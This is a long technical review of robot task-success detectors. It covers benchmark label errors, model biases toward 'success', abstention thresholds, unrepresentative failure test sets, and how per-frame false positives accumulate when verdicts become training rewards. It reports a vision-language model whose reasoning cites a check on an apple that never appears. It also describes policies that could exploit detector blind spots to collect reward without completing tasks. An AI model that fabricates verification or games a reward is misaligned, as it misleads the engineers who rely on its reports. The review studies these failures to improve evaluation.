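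Lù and colleagues found that the rules in web-agent benchmarks err mostly by rejecting valid work. One task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered correctly in a full sentence but was marked wrong because the rule accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park". Compared with expert labels on all the benchmarks combined, the rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. On one benchmark, WebArena, the rules gave a success rate of 25.6% for an agent based on GPT-4o and 29.5% for one based on Qwen2.5-VL. The expert labels gave 42.3% and 33.3%, which reverses the order.

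If an evaluator used these rules as reference labels, even a detector that always agreed with the experts would score poorly. Its measured precision would equal the rules' recall, 55.9%, because the rules accept only that share of real successes. Its measured recall would equal the rules' precision, 83.8%. Label errors would make nearly half of its acceptances count as false positives.

Sensors on the robot can err in the opposite direction, indicating success when the task has failed. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* uses a simulated two-armed robot that either passes a cube from one arm to the other or inserts a peg. The robot reports success based on a simple check of its joint data, and the simulator's record of the object's position gives the true outcome. Of the attempts reported as successes, 238 of 500 transfers and 159 of 500 insertions were failures.

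These shares are weak evidence of how often real robots make the mistake, because the experiment moved objects and varied their friction to produce failures. The experiment is more informative about which data reveal the failures. One classifier received statistics on the speed of the arm joints, and another received only the object's position and area in the final camera image. Each was tested on 150 new attempts per task.

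| Task | False successes caught from joint data | False successes caught from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

Failed transfers changed the load on the arm, which left a clearer trace in its movement than a peg beside the socket did. Even the 65% is optimistic, since sensor noise on a real robot would hide the speed differences of about one part in a thousand that the classifier relied on. The scripted controller also adjusted its path to the peg's true position, which a learned policy might not do in the same way. The image results are for clean simulated scenes, where a colour filter could find the object, so they don't show that a vision-language model would do as well.

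### Answering "success" when in doubt

A detector that must answer yes or no needs a default for unclear evidence. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest open model in their comparison, and concluded that its default was "success". For a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer, and the model accepted the attempt. For a failed stack, the model checked for a reason to reject the attempt, found none, and accepted it.

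The model's reasoning sometimes included evidence that didn't exist. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the apple doesn't appear in any later frame, but the model's reasoning includes a check with the result that the apple is clearly visible in the bowl.

Navasardyan and colleagues read a small share of the errors informally, without a fixed protocol, and say that none of these observations has statistical support. They did measure the length of the reasoning, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. So the errors don't come from thinking too briefly about hard cases. Difficult attempts probably cause both the extra length and the mistakes, so shorter reasoning wouldn't necessarily help.

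Other models lean differently. When GPT-6.1 Sol judged the RoboCasa365 attempts directly, it accepted 14.5% of failures and rejected 13.4% of successes, so it leaned neither way. GPT-5 leaned towards "failure" in Wu and Gao's test. Engineers therefore have to measure this tendency for each model and prompt.

The prompt can also set the default label for unclear cases. Lyu and colleagues told their model to label an attempt a failure if it couldn't confirm every condition. The final version accepted 5.8% of failures and rejected only 1.2% of successes, but they didn't test how much the instruction contributed. Their model received three camera views and six moments from each attempt. With a single blocked view, the same instruction could make a detector reject most of the successes hidden from the camera.

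### Letting a detector abstain

Instead of choosing a default, a detector can answer "unclear" and leave the decision to a person. The simplest way to do this is with two thresholds. Suppose a person's check costs *c* and always gives the right answer, and *C*_FP and *C*_FN are again the costs of a false positive and a false negative. For an attempt with a calibrated success probability *p*, the detector should

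$$\text{accept if } p\ge 1-\frac{c}{C_{FP}},\qquad \text{reject if } p\le\frac{c}{C_{FN}},$$

and abstain in between. In the earlier retry example, a false positive wastes 300 seconds and a false negative 30. If a check takes 10 seconds, the robot should continue when *p* is at least 0.967, retry when it is at most 0.333, and otherwise ask.

A detector that abstains should be scored on both the share of attempts it answers and the error rate among those answers. The hypothetical detector below judged 200 attempts. Each successive row excludes more of the attempts with probabilities closest to 0.5.

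| Attempts answered | Share answered | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 40 | 20% |
| 160 | 80% | 20 | 12.5% |
| 120 | 60% | 6 | 5% |
| 80 | 40% | 2 | 2.5% |

Abstaining at random would leave the error rate at about 20% in every row. The rate falls instead, so the detector is more likely to abstain on cases it would have misjudged. An error rate of 2.5% is hard to interpret without knowing that the detector answered only 40% of cases, and two detectors are comparable only when they answer the same share. The evaluator should also count how many successes and failures went unanswered, because a detector could reach a low error rate by answering only on obvious failures.

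This score still requires a reference label for every attempt. If people can't tell the outcome from the recording, "unclear" is the right answer. Chen argues that a detector shouldn't confidently label an outcome that nobody can observe, and an evaluator can test for this directly with the 65 unclear videos in the release. A detector that abstained on 50 of them and on 10 of the 135 clear ones would recognise most of the cases that a person couldn't decide. One that gave most of the 65 a probability above 0.95 would be overconfident, even if its guesses were right. No pair of thresholds would help with those overconfident predictions, or with cases where the model wrongly reports seeing an apple in the bowl.

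Abstention can also distort an estimated success rate. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts succeed, and the detector abstains on 5 successes and 25 failures and classifies the other 70 correctly. The success rate among the answered attempts is 35/70, or 50%. Counting the unanswered attempts as all failures or all successes gives a range from 35% to 65%. Checking those 30 by hand would recover the true 40%, but if the images don't show whether the task succeeded, someone has to inspect the scene before it is reset.

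## Which failures the test clips contain

Even when every reference label is correct, a detector's measured error rates hold only for attempts like those in the test. Guan and colleagues showed this with their simulated robot arm that places a cube in a tray. In 40 scenes, they made the arm fail by keeping hold of the cube, either above the tray's rim or below it. The detector accepted none of the 160 failures above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it. A test with only the failures above the rim would have given a false-positive rate of 0%, and one with equal numbers of both would have given 46%.

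The false-positive rate is a weighted average. If a share *w*ₖ of the failures are of type *k*, and the detector accepts a share *a*ₖ of that type, then

$$\text{FPR}=\sum_k w_k\,a_k$$

In a published test, the share of each failure type depends on how people collected the clips. A policy in use will produce failures in different proportions, possibly including types that the test never covered.

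### How researchers obtain failures

An organic failure happens while a policy or a person is trying to succeed. For example, a peg stops just short of full insertion, or a gripper closes beside the object. Many datasets contain few organic failures, so researchers also make failures on purpose. In a staged failure, a person steers the arm into a mistake, or a script sets the outcome beforehand. To make an edited failure, researchers take a recording of a success and cut off the ending, alter or reverse the movement, or pair the unchanged recording with an instruction for another task.

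Staged and edited failures are easy to produce, and their labels are rarely in doubt. But Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the procedure that produced a clip also determines its label, so a detector can score well by recognising traces of the procedure.

If every failure in a training set is made by cutting a successful recording short, the failures end with the arm still over the table, whereas the intact recordings usually end after it has withdrawn. A detector could then correctly classify nearly every test clip built the same way by checking where the arm is. But it would also count an attempt as a success when the policy misses the peg and withdraws the arm.

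When a failure clip is made by swapping the instruction, the video shows a robot competently doing a different task. The detector can reject the clip by comparing the object in the instruction with the object that moved, without checking, for example, whether a ring is on its peg. Staged failures probably differ from real ones in less obvious ways. An operator asked to record a failed grasp might stop well short of the object, whereas a policy would miss by a few millimetres.

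### Early tests on new tasks and cameras

In 2023, Du and colleagues studied how well a detector's accuracy carries over to new attempts. In their simulated household, they compared their fine-tuned Flamingo model with a detector that another team had designed for that environment. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Test attempts | Fine-tuned Flamingo | Specialised detector |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings, familiar policies and tasks | 83.4% | 80.6% |
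| New policies, familiar tasks | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New policies, new tasks | 59.3% | 49.9% |

Changing only the policies did not lower the detectors' scores. When the tasks changed as well, Flamingo's score fell by about 25 points and the specialised detector's fell to chance. Some of the new tasks were similar to the training tasks. For example, one was to arrange objects in a square, and the training tasks had included arcs and triangles.

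On the real robot arm that handled gears, Du and colleagues trained the detectors on footage from a camera at the front of the workspace and tested them on footage from one at the back. Flamingo lost at most 8 points on any of the six tasks. The specialised classifiers lost between 12 and 48 points, and the one for inserting a medium gear fell from 98.4% to 53.1%. But the front-camera test set included all the training recordings, so part of each loss may come from testing outside the training data rather than from moving the camera.

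The third test used Ego4D, a collection of videos of everyday activities filmed with head-mounted cameras. The researchers created the failure clips by editing these videos. For each action, they took frames from before the object changed state and labelled them "not successful". The fine-tuned model reached 99% balanced accuracy on the training clips and 62% on new videos. If it had learned a simple general cue, it would probably have done well on the new videos too, so it seems to have memorised much of its training set.

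Luo found a similar limit with MiniGPT-4, using clips from earlier in successful demonstrations as failures. After training on 25 recordings of a robot sweeping a cloth across a table, the model reached 95% accuracy on new recordings from the same setup. After training on 400 recordings from another collection with a different setup, it reached 52% and rejected 94% of the successes. Adding those 400 recordings to the original 25 lowered accuracy from 95% to 90%.

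### Thirteen detectors on fourteen sources

Each of these tests used clips from one or two collections. For FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues gathered 2,197 attempts (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes) from 14 public sources, two of them simulated. Based on the origin they give for each source, 848 of the failures (72%) are organic, 168 are staged and 100 are edited. The origin of the other 60 is undocumented.

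The evaluation covered six general-purpose models, two models trained for general robot work, and five specialised failure detectors. The main score is the mean balanced accuracy over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B at 0.75. The best specialised detector, Guardian, scored 0.63.

The average conceals large differences between sources, as these six show.

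| Source | Attempts | Origin of failures | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Mean of 13 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | six manipulation tasks | staged | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL | moving items between bins | organic | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| UR5-Fail | picking, placing, pushing | organic | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| ArmnetBench | stacking, inserting, folding | organic | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
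| RH20T | many everyday skills | organic | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE | assembly on a task board | organic | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Gemini 3 Flash's published scores average 0.73 on the six real-robot sources with organic failures, 0.79 on two with staged failures and 0.83 on two with edited ones. This order is consistent with artificial failures being easier to detect, but the evidence is thin because the sources also differ in robots, cameras and tasks, and Gemini's scores on the two staged sources differ by 0.23. Another staged source, REFLECT, contains only failures, and Gemini detected just 40% of them. GPT-4o did slightly worse on the edited failures than on the organic ones.

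#### Specialised detectors away from home

All five specialised detectors scored below their base models, but two of them, including Guardian, did so by only 0.002 and 0.003, which is too little to show that fine-tuning did harm. Guardian came this close only because of two sources that its own developers published, on which it scored 0.85 and 0.74, against 0.56 and 0.58 for its base model. On the other eleven sources it averaged 0.596, against 0.639 for the base model.

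Guardian's 0.85 comes from a source that contains edited failures, so traces of editing could explain it. They can't explain the 0.74 on UR5-Fail, where a policy failed by itself. A detector may also benefit from familiar camera positions, objects or labelling rules.

A detector doesn't necessarily have an advantage on recordings from its own developers' collection, either. RoboFAC-7B, which labels nearly every clip a failure, scored 0.53 on such recordings, compared with 0.68 for its base model.

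#### Seeing movement and seeing contact

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the differences between sources mainly to what a detector has to see. In PhAIL, 61 of the 67 failures are attempts that ran out of time. The detector can often judge these by checking whether the item has reached the other bin, a move that changes many pixels in the image.

Success in assembly depends on contact between parts. In a shot of the whole workspace, a fully seated connector may differ by only a few dozen pixels from one resting on the rim of its socket. No detector exceeded 0.60 on REASSEMBLE in the main comparison. With 124 attempts, the 95% interval around 0.60 extends about 9 points each way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

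The explanation is plausible but hasn't been tested as a general rule. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected errors by hand and did not label the whole benchmark by the type of evidence each attempt requires. They also suggest that REASSEMBLE may be difficult because the detector needs to know how the parts on its particular board fit together.

### Cropping the picture and taking a vote

Cropping images might help when the decisive area is tiny. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, but not the label, and had it draw a rectangle around the region that would show whether the task succeeded. They cropped the fixed-camera images to that rectangle, left moving-camera images whole, and ran the same model as the detector on the resulting images.

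Cropping raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0015). The largest gain, almost 11 points, was on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated attempts with small objects in a wide view. On PhAIL and the edited Bridge recordings, cropping lowered the score by 4 to 5 points. On REASSEMBLE, it raised the score only from 0.567 to 0.591.

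Another experiment used Gemma-4-31B as the detector with Gemini's rectangles. The score was 0.768 on the original images, 0.787 with cropping, and 0.784 with everything outside the rectangle blacked out. Enlarging the crop to the original frame size gave only 0.774, so the benefit seems to come from removing distractions rather than from magnifying the contact point.

Combining detectors helped even less. A majority vote of the three strongest scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much to run. It scored 0.55 on contact-rich assembly. The three detectors were individually wrong on 24%, 26% and 31% of attempts. If their errors were independent, the vote would be wrong on about 18%, but it was wrong on about 22%. All three lack the same evidence when the contact point is hidden or too small to make out, so they tend to fail on the same attempts.

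### Current models on familiar and unfamiliar robots

Chen tested newer general models than those in FailBench, both on the small SO-101 arm and on attempts from labs and robots outside RoboJev's robot-specific training data. The table gives balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. RoboJev and its base model received ten frames, plus final views from other cameras where available, and the other models received four frames.

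| Model | SO-101, all eight tasks | SO-101, two withheld tasks | Unseen labs and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 92.5% | 78.2% |
| JEV-27B-VL (its base model) | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 96.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 96.3% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 88.8% | 74.4% |

Fine-tuning mainly improved the model on tasks it had trained on. The gain was 7 points over all eight SO-101 tasks, but only 1.2 points on the two that Chen kept out of the training data, unclipping a cable and inserting a ring. A gain of 1.2 points is equivalent to one verdict among 80 attempts.

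The four commercial models also scored 14 to 18 points lower on the unseen robots than on the SO-101. "Unseen" means that RoboJev wasn't trained on these robots, and nobody outside the companies knows which robot videos the commercial models were trained on. Chen didn't fine-tune the commercial models on the SO-101, so the unseen robots' attempts are probably harder to judge, at least from four frames.

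The 459 attempts in that set cover eight combinations of lab, robot and viewpoint, some of which use SO-101 arms in other labs. One combination supplies 218 of the attempts, so a detector that did badly only on that combination would appear to be bad at unfamiliar robots in general.

Navasardyan and colleagues used clips that apparently come from the same release. They warn that the release's creators did not document how they verified the labels, so Navasardyan's team reviewed the clips itself. On these 120 clips, the older Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 with the full videos, higher than any of the newer models in Chen's test. The two tests used different clips and inputs, so this doesn't show that the older model is better.

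### The wording of the instruction

A test set also fixes the wording of each instruction, but the person who later uses the detector may word it differently. For example, they may write "the radish is in the pink bowl" where the test set had "put the radish in the pink bowl".

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* measures the effect using 2,390 real-robot recordings and 21,673 reworded instructions, about nine per recording. Three language models checked each rewording, and the researchers discarded it if any of them found a change in meaning. The models under test graded each attempt from 1 to 5. A recording counted as contradictory if it got a 1 or 2 with one wording and a 4 or 5 with another. The table shows the share of contradictory recordings.

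| Model | Synonyms | Changed sentence structure | Action reworded as a goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |

These figures overstate the risk for someone who uses a single wording, because one differing answer among nine counts as a contradiction. For GPT-5.1, a rewording from the last column reversed the original judgement 10% of the time, not 30%. RoboReward-4B's stability may be partly due to the choice of recordings, which come from a benchmark that its developers published.

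Instability also affected which attempts a model chose. In one experiment, each model chose the attempt it judged best out of 20 at a task. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average grading error, but the attempts they chose had average true grades of 3.2 and 4.0, respectively. Random choices would have averaged 3.2 and perfect choices 4.6.

In Luo's much smaller test, eight rewordings of the cloth-sweeping instruction lowered balanced accuracy only from 95% to 94%, whereas image changes such as rotation and blur lowered it to 75%. One task is too few to generalise from, and an average can hide changed verdicts if some become right while others become wrong.

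Averaging the grades over five additional rewordings reduced contradictions in all the models tested this way, but did not eliminate them. A simpler precaution is to test the detector with the exact instructions it will receive in use. Chen did not test RoboJev's sensitivity to wording.

### Tested on one source, used on another

Many groups test a detector on whatever labelled recordings they have and then use it on other data. The difference is especially large when the detector later judges generated videos.

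*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) presented a system later known as WorldGym. Quevedo and colleagues checked GPT-4o on recordings from a simulator and a real robot before using it to judge videos from a model that predicts what the camera would see. On the real-robot recordings, GPT-4o accepted 81% of the successes. Navasardyan and colleagues put its balanced accuracy on these recordings at 0.89, which implies that it accepted only about 3% of the failures.

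When Quevedo and colleagues added random noise to a policy's movements, its true success rate in the simulator fell to 9%, but the estimate from generated videos was 50%. If the videos had been faithful and GPT-4o had made errors at the same rates as on real recordings, the estimate could not have been much above 12%. They attribute the excess to the video model, which tends to generate false successes for unfamiliar movements. GPT-4o may also have accepted more failures because the generated videos looked different from real recordings. Checking GPT-4o on real recordings can't separate these explanations, so a person would have to label some of the generated videos.

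In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 agreed with the simulator's labels on 81.6% of 256 original clips, but on only 64.5% and 66.4% of the versions generated by two video models. The errors on the generated versions were largely rejected successes, the opposite of the bias with the noisy policy, so an engineer can't assume whether generated video will raise or lower the measured success rate.

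Some checks are also too small to measure error rates precisely. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 48 real attempts before using it to judge generated ones. Claude accepted all 24 successes but also 6 of the 24 failures. Its true false-positive rate on such recordings could be anywhere from 10% to 47%, and that range doesn't account for the switch to generated video.

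A detector's mistakes matter more when its verdicts train a policy. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses GPT-4o's verdicts on generated videos as the reward, and the prompt includes a warning that the video may contain artifacts. This warning could help GPT-4o ignore a blurred gripper, but it could also lead it to count a clip as a success when an object jumps into a bowl without contact. Measuring which effect is larger would require labelled examples of such videos.

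### Collecting a representative test set

The test attempts should come from the robot, cameras and tasks that the detector will be used with, and the instructions should be worded like those it will receive. If the detector's outputs will be used to train a policy, it is most important that the failures come from that policy.

Guan and colleagues' first test set contained a range of staged end states, but whenever the arm was still holding the cube over the tray, the cube was above the rim. With the low front camera, their detector accepted none of the failures in the set, so they classified this setup as having no blind spot. They then used the detector to select training attempts for the policy. In 81% of the failures it accepted, the arm never let go of the cube.

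In their later experiment, the detector accepted a growing share of such failures as the policy improved, which shows how to make a test more useful. The table splits these failures by cube height.

| | Untrained policy | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, cube at or above the rim | 66 of 1,093 (6%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |
| Accepted, cube below the rim | 431 of 499 (86%) | 82 of 91 (90%) |
| Share of these failures below the rim | 31% | 52% |
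| Accepted overall | 31% | 49% |

The detector's acceptance rate at each height barely changed, so almost all of the overall rise came from the larger share of low failures. Applying the untrained policy's two rates to the new mix of failures predicts an acceptance rate of 48%, and the observed rate was 49%. Someone who had measured the two rates separately could have predicted the rise by checking where the trained policy left the cube, but the overall rate of 31% would not have been enough.

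An evaluator should therefore report the acceptance rate for each type of failure as well as the overall rate. Navasardyan and colleagues deliberately spread FailBench's sample across types of failure within each source, which is good for finding weaknesses but not suited to estimating the overall rate for any one policy. The evaluator needs a random sample of the policy's failures for that, or has to weight the acceptance rate for each type by how often the policy produces it.

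The scenes also have to be realistic. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, policies acted on the wrong object about 30% of the time in cluttered settings, and these mistakes accounted for almost all of the drop in success as clutter increased. A test on a tidy table would contain few of them. Navasardyan and colleagues judged from the errors they inspected by hand that detectors mostly catch wrong-object failures. Evaluators can't assume this of every detector, though, because Robometer accepted most such failures in *CriticHack*.

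Random sampling can miss rare types of failure. If a type makes up 2% of a policy's failures, a random sample of 60 failures has a 30% chance of containing none. Staged failures help because a person can place the cube just below the rim or the peg just short of its socket as often as the test requires. The evaluator should keep the staged results separate from the random sample's so that they don't distort the total.

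Evaluators also have to renew the sample as the policy learns, and this takes longer as the policy improves. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the untrained policy succeeded 67% of the time, so collecting 60 failures would take about 180 attempts. The trained policy succeeded 97% of the time and would need about 2,000. At the ten seconds of active work per attempt reported for *ArmnetBench v0.1*, this would take half an hour for the untrained policy and five and a half hours for the trained one.

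## From frame verdicts to an episode verdict

Most of the tests described so far asked a detector for one verdict on a finished attempt. A robot that learns by trial and error often needs verdicts while it is still moving, so that the attempt can stop once the task is done. The detector may then judge the scene a hundred times in one episode, which is a single attempt, after which someone resets the scene.

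A frame verdict covers one moment, for example whether the ring is on the peg in a single image. A clip verdict covers a few seconds. Du and colleagues used clips of about seven seconds and showed their model eight frames from each. An episode verdict, such as RoboJev's, covers the whole attempt.

A detector's score on frames is a poor guide to its score on episodes. Suppose a detector judges 100 failed attempts of 100 frames each and wrongly accepts 100 of the 10,000 frames, a false-positive rate of 1%. If one accepted frame is enough to count an attempt as a success, the detector accepts all 100 attempts when each contains one error, but only one attempt when all the errors fall in it.

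### Two rules for combining clips

Du and colleagues turned clip verdicts into episode verdicts in two ways. For the gear tasks, where success is an end state, an episode counted as a success if the first clip was judged a failure and the last a success. For the simulated household, where they treated success as a behaviour, an episode counted as a success if any clip was judged successful.

The table applies both rules to inserting a gear, assuming that every clip verdict is correct.

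| What happens | Clip verdicts | First-and-last rule | Any-clip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gear goes in and stays in | no, yes, yes | success | success |
| Gear goes in and comes out again | no, yes, no | failure | success |
| Gear is in place from the start | yes, yes, yes | failure | success |
| Gear goes in during the first clip and stays | yes, yes, yes | failure | success |

Unlike the any-clip rule, the first-and-last rule handles the undone insertion correctly. The any-clip rule is right for a behaviour such as hitting a candle with a pillow, because nothing the agent does later can undo the hit, and the last clip may not show it. But the household tasks also included end states, such as placing a cactus to the left of a sofa. The any-clip rule would accept an agent that put the cactus there and then carried it away.

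The last two rows of the table have identical clip verdicts, although the robot did nothing in one and succeeded quickly in the other. A clip counts as successful if the gear goes in during it, so the first-and-last rule rejects any insertion completed in the first seven seconds. Checking the first frame instead of the first clip would avoid this.

Detector errors also affect the rules differently. Suppose a clip detector has a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 5% and errors that are independent across clips. Each episode has ten clips, and in a successful episode the last five show the completed task. The first-and-last rule accepts 86% of successes and 5% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of 90%. The any-clip rule accepts nearly all successes but also 40% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of 80%.

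### How false positives accumulate

The 40% comes from a general formula. If a detector wrongly accepts a failed state with probability *f*, it correctly rejects it with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that it correctly rejects *T* independent checks in a row is (1 − *f*)ᵀ, so the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

| False-positive rate per check | 10 checks | 100 checks | 240 checks |
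|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 21% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 11% |

A detector that is wrong about one failed frame in a hundred will accept 63% of failed attempts at some point during 100 checks. Holding that to 5% requires a per-check false-positive rate of about 0.05%.

Du and colleagues' results for two purpose-built household detectors are consistent with this. One detector judged the whole episode at once from 32 frames. The other judged every frame separately and counted the episode as a success if any frame was positive. The whole-episode detector had a balanced accuracy of 80.6% on familiar policies and 85.4% on new ones, compared with 71.7% and 70.4% for the frame-by-frame detector. Accumulated false positives are only one possible explanation for the gap, because the detectors also had different architectures and balanced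 accuracy doesn't separate false positives from false negatives.

### Errors are not independent

Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same, so a detector that misreads one will probably misread the other. This lowers the chance that an episode contains a false positive, because the same number of wrong frames falls into fewer episodes. Suppose 1% of failed frames are false positives and each error lasts five frames on average. The chance that a 100-frame episode contains a false positive is then about 19%, compared with 63% if errors were independent. In general, if the average false-positive rate per frame is *f*, the chance that an episode of *T* frames contains a false positive is between *f* and *Tf*, capped at 100%.

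A real-robot system shows how far the independent formula can be from practice. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which trains robot arms on jobs such as inserting computer memory and fitting a timing belt. For nearly every task, a small image classifier judges the current camera images and supplies a sparse reward. To train it, the researchers typically spend about five minutes steering the robot through about ten attempts, which yields 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples. The classifier generally exceeds 95% accuracy on the evaluation data.

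Ten attempts of about ten seconds each yield these 1,200 examples, or roughly 12 per second. At that rate, a five-second attempt would be checked 60 times. If errors were independent and each check had a 5% false-positive rate, about 95% of failed attempts would earn a false reward. But the trained policies reached a 100% success rate on every task, and a computer started up after the robot assembled parts of its motherboard.

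The false-positive rate was probably much lower than 5%. If the evaluation data had the same mix of examples, a classifier with 95% accuracy could have made all its errors on successes, giving it a recall of 70% and no false positives. To guard against errors, Luo and colleagues describe collecting extra examples of the states the classifier gets wrong. A person also watches the robot during training and can take control, so the policies' success isn't evidence that the classifier would be safe to use unsupervised.

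A policy can also push the risk above the independent figure, because it needs to find only one view that the detector wrongly accepts, however rare that view is in the test data. The cube-and-tray detector studied by Guan and colleagues accepted most final images in which the gripper still held the cube below the tray's rim. An arm passes through that position during a normal placement, just before it releases the cube. If the same detector checked every frame, it would probably report success before the release, and the policy would never have to learn to open the gripper.

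### Ending the episode at the first positive

In the experiments by Baumli and colleagues, an episode ended when the detector first returned "success" or when time ran out. This saves time and keeps the robot from acting after it has finished the task. But it makes a single false positive final, because no later frame can correct it.

False positives also cut short attempts that would have succeeded. Suppose a policy would complete its task on step 60 and the detector checks every step. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, about 45% of these attempts would end before the task was done, and the policy would still get the reward for them.

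In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give their model, Robometer, a similar role in an experiment with a real arm. They ended an episode as a success when the success probability at the latest step exceeded 0.6, and otherwise stopped it after 240 steps. In a two-stage task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. A positive verdict in the first stage switched the instruction to the second and restarted the time limit, so a false positive would have sent the robot to cover an empty pot.

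The base reward in the single-stage task was −1 for each step without success and 0 for success, plus a progress score between 0 and 1 at every step. An early positive verdict therefore means the policy avoids many small penalties, even if it is wrong.

A threshold of 0.6 is also less strict than it looks. The developers weighted the training data so that success frames and other frames counted equally. If the output is otherwise calibrated, a score of 0.6 means a 60% probability of success when half the frames show success, but only about 1.5% when one frame in 100 does. But most frames probably score well away from the threshold, and in this experiment the developers counted 18 true positives and no false positives from Robometer.

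### Comparing the remedies

The table compares four stopping rules for a failed attempt of 100 frames. The detector's false-positive rate is 1% per frame, except in the last row, where a higher threshold lowers it to 0.05%.

| Rule | Attempt accepted, independent errors | Attempt accepted, errors lasting five frames on average | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first positive | 63% | 19% | none |
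| Stop after two positives in a row | 1% | 15% | misses brief successes |
| Judge only at the end | 1% | 1% | no early stop |
| Stop at the first positive, higher threshold | 5% | 1% | lower recall |

#### Several positives in a row

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a system similar to HIL-SERL, combines the second rule with a high threshold. An episode ends in success only when the classifier's probability exceeds 0.95 on two consecutive frames or a person confirms the success. The rule is meant to suppress isolated false positives, and the table shows that it does this very well. It is much less effective against errors that last, because the robot runs at ten steps per second and the second frame arrives only a tenth of a second after the first. Requiring positives over a full second would help more, but it would delay every stop and miss any success that lasted less than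 a second.

Requiring more consecutive frames doesn't help if the detector misreads the scene throughout the episode. In a candy-pushing task, Zhang and colleagues changed the scene twice during training. A fixed classifier's balanced accuracy, measured against human confirmations, fell to about 46%, no better than guessing. A classifier that kept learning from the confirmations ended at about 96%. These figures are rough because real successes that nobody confirmed counted as failures. They also don't separate false positives from missed successes.

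When the updating classifier labels a frame a success and no person confirms it, the frame enters the classifier's training data as a failure. This keeps the classifier from learning from its own false positives, but it also teaches it to reject some real successes. Zhang and colleagues accept that bias because a false positive can end an episode and corrupt what the policy learns afterwards.

#### A higher threshold

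Raising the threshold reduces recall on whole episodes less than on single frames, if the success lasts for several frames. A detector that recognises only 30% of success frames has a 97% chance of recognising at least one of ten, if its misses are independent. But if the gripper hides the peg in all ten frames, the detector may miss every one.

#### Judging only at the end

With a single check, false positives can't accumulate. The robot also has to keep the task complete until the time limit, which is stricter than reaching the goal once and is an advantage when the end state should last. Most of the accepted attempts at the two-mug task described earlier would have failed this requirement after one more second.

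With a large model, checking an attempt once is also much faster than checking it after every step. Chen measured a median of 0.26 seconds per verdict for RoboJev on one data-centre processor, so scoring an attempt after each of 100 steps would take about 26 seconds.

Earlier frames can help a detector judge an episode at its end. On unseen labs and robots, RoboJev's AUROC was 0.890 with ten frames but 0.776 with only the final frames. Its training included examples with only final views, so an unfamiliar input format is unlikely to explain the whole drop. A final image can show a ring on a peg, but not whether the ring was there from the start. A few earlier frames may be enough. RoboJev's base model reached 0.880 with four frames and 0.900 with ten, although the prompts also differed.

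Du and colleagues' purpose-built gear classifiers scored between 97% and 99% on episodes from the familiar camera using only the first and last frames, and adding more frames didn't help. Each classifier handled one task from a fixed viewpoint, so these results are weak evidence of how a general detector would perform on a new robot.

#### Measuring the whole rule

An engineer can avoid assuming that frame errors are independent by testing the complete stopping rule on recorded failures and counting the attempts in which it would have declared success at any point. If this happens in none of 59 independent failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate per episode is 5%, regardless of how errors cluster within an attempt. Counting frames instead can make a small test look large. HIL-SERL's 1,000 negative examples come from about ten attempts, and ten failed attempts without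 a false positive would leave an upper bound of 26%.

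## Random errors when the verdict is a sparse reward

Suppose an engineer measures a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on labelled attempts, and decides to train a policy on the detector's verdicts. The reasoning is that a detector that is usually right will usually reward the right behaviour. That follows if four things are true:

- The test attempts resemble the policy's attempts.
- Successes are about as common among the policy's attempts as they were in the test.
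- Errors don't depend on how the policy fails, so the detector accepts a near miss as rarely as an attempt that never touched the object.
- All of this stays true as training changes the policy.

Test clips often differ from a policy's own attempts, and a policy that has barely begun to learn has a far lower success rate than a balanced test set. Here, errors are random if, among attempts with the same outcome, they don't depend on what the policy does. If they stay random throughout training, they don't change the direction of learning but can make it much slower.

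### How random errors change the reward

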